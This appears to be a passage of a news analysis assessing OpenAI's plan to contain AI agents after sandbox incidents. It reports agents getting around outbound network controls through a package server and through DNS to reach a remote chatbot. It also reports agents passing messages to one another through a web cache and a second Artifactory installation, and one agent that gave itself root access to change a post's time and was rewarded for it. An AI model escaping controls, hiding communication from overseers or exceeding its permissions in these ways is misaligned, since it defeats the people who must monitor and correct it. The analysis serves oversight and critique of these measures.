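The separate network controls are one of the plan's strongest parts. OpenAI's existing outbound controls blocked one agent in July until it found a way around them through the package server. If OpenAI closes such indirect routes, an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine will still have to get past the network controls.

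The web cache needs the most scrutiny. Agents misused an earlier version of this service in May, and their second message board was in the package server's cache. A cache keeps a record of what its users request, so agents can use it to pass messages unless OpenAI separates the runs or prevents one run's requests from changing what others see. The plan says supporting services must not become a less protected way out, but gives no details about separating runs within the cache. Cleaning up one server would not be enough, because by June 17 agents were also exchanging messages through a second installation of Artifactory.

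OpenAI promises regular automated tests in which its own models look for flaws and check whether important controls still work. These tests could catch outdated software, such as the unpatched kernel that Green criticized. However, the plan sets no deadline for installing fixes, and a known flaw remains exploitable until it is fixed.

The 30-minute rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause, which is a clear improvement on the June decision to let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI also plans much wider monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions.

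Removing the agents' motive to bypass limits will be harder. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. It discovered that its browser had root access, gave itself the same access and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. So more agents will meet tasks they can finish only by bypassing a limit.

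OpenAI lists many of these measures under "Changes made", but when it published the report it was still developing the automated security tests and the tool for stopping evaluations across the company. Its network controls also still left a way out. An agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot, and this time OpenAI responded by pausing further training of its latest internal model, about a month after the report, as Green notes.
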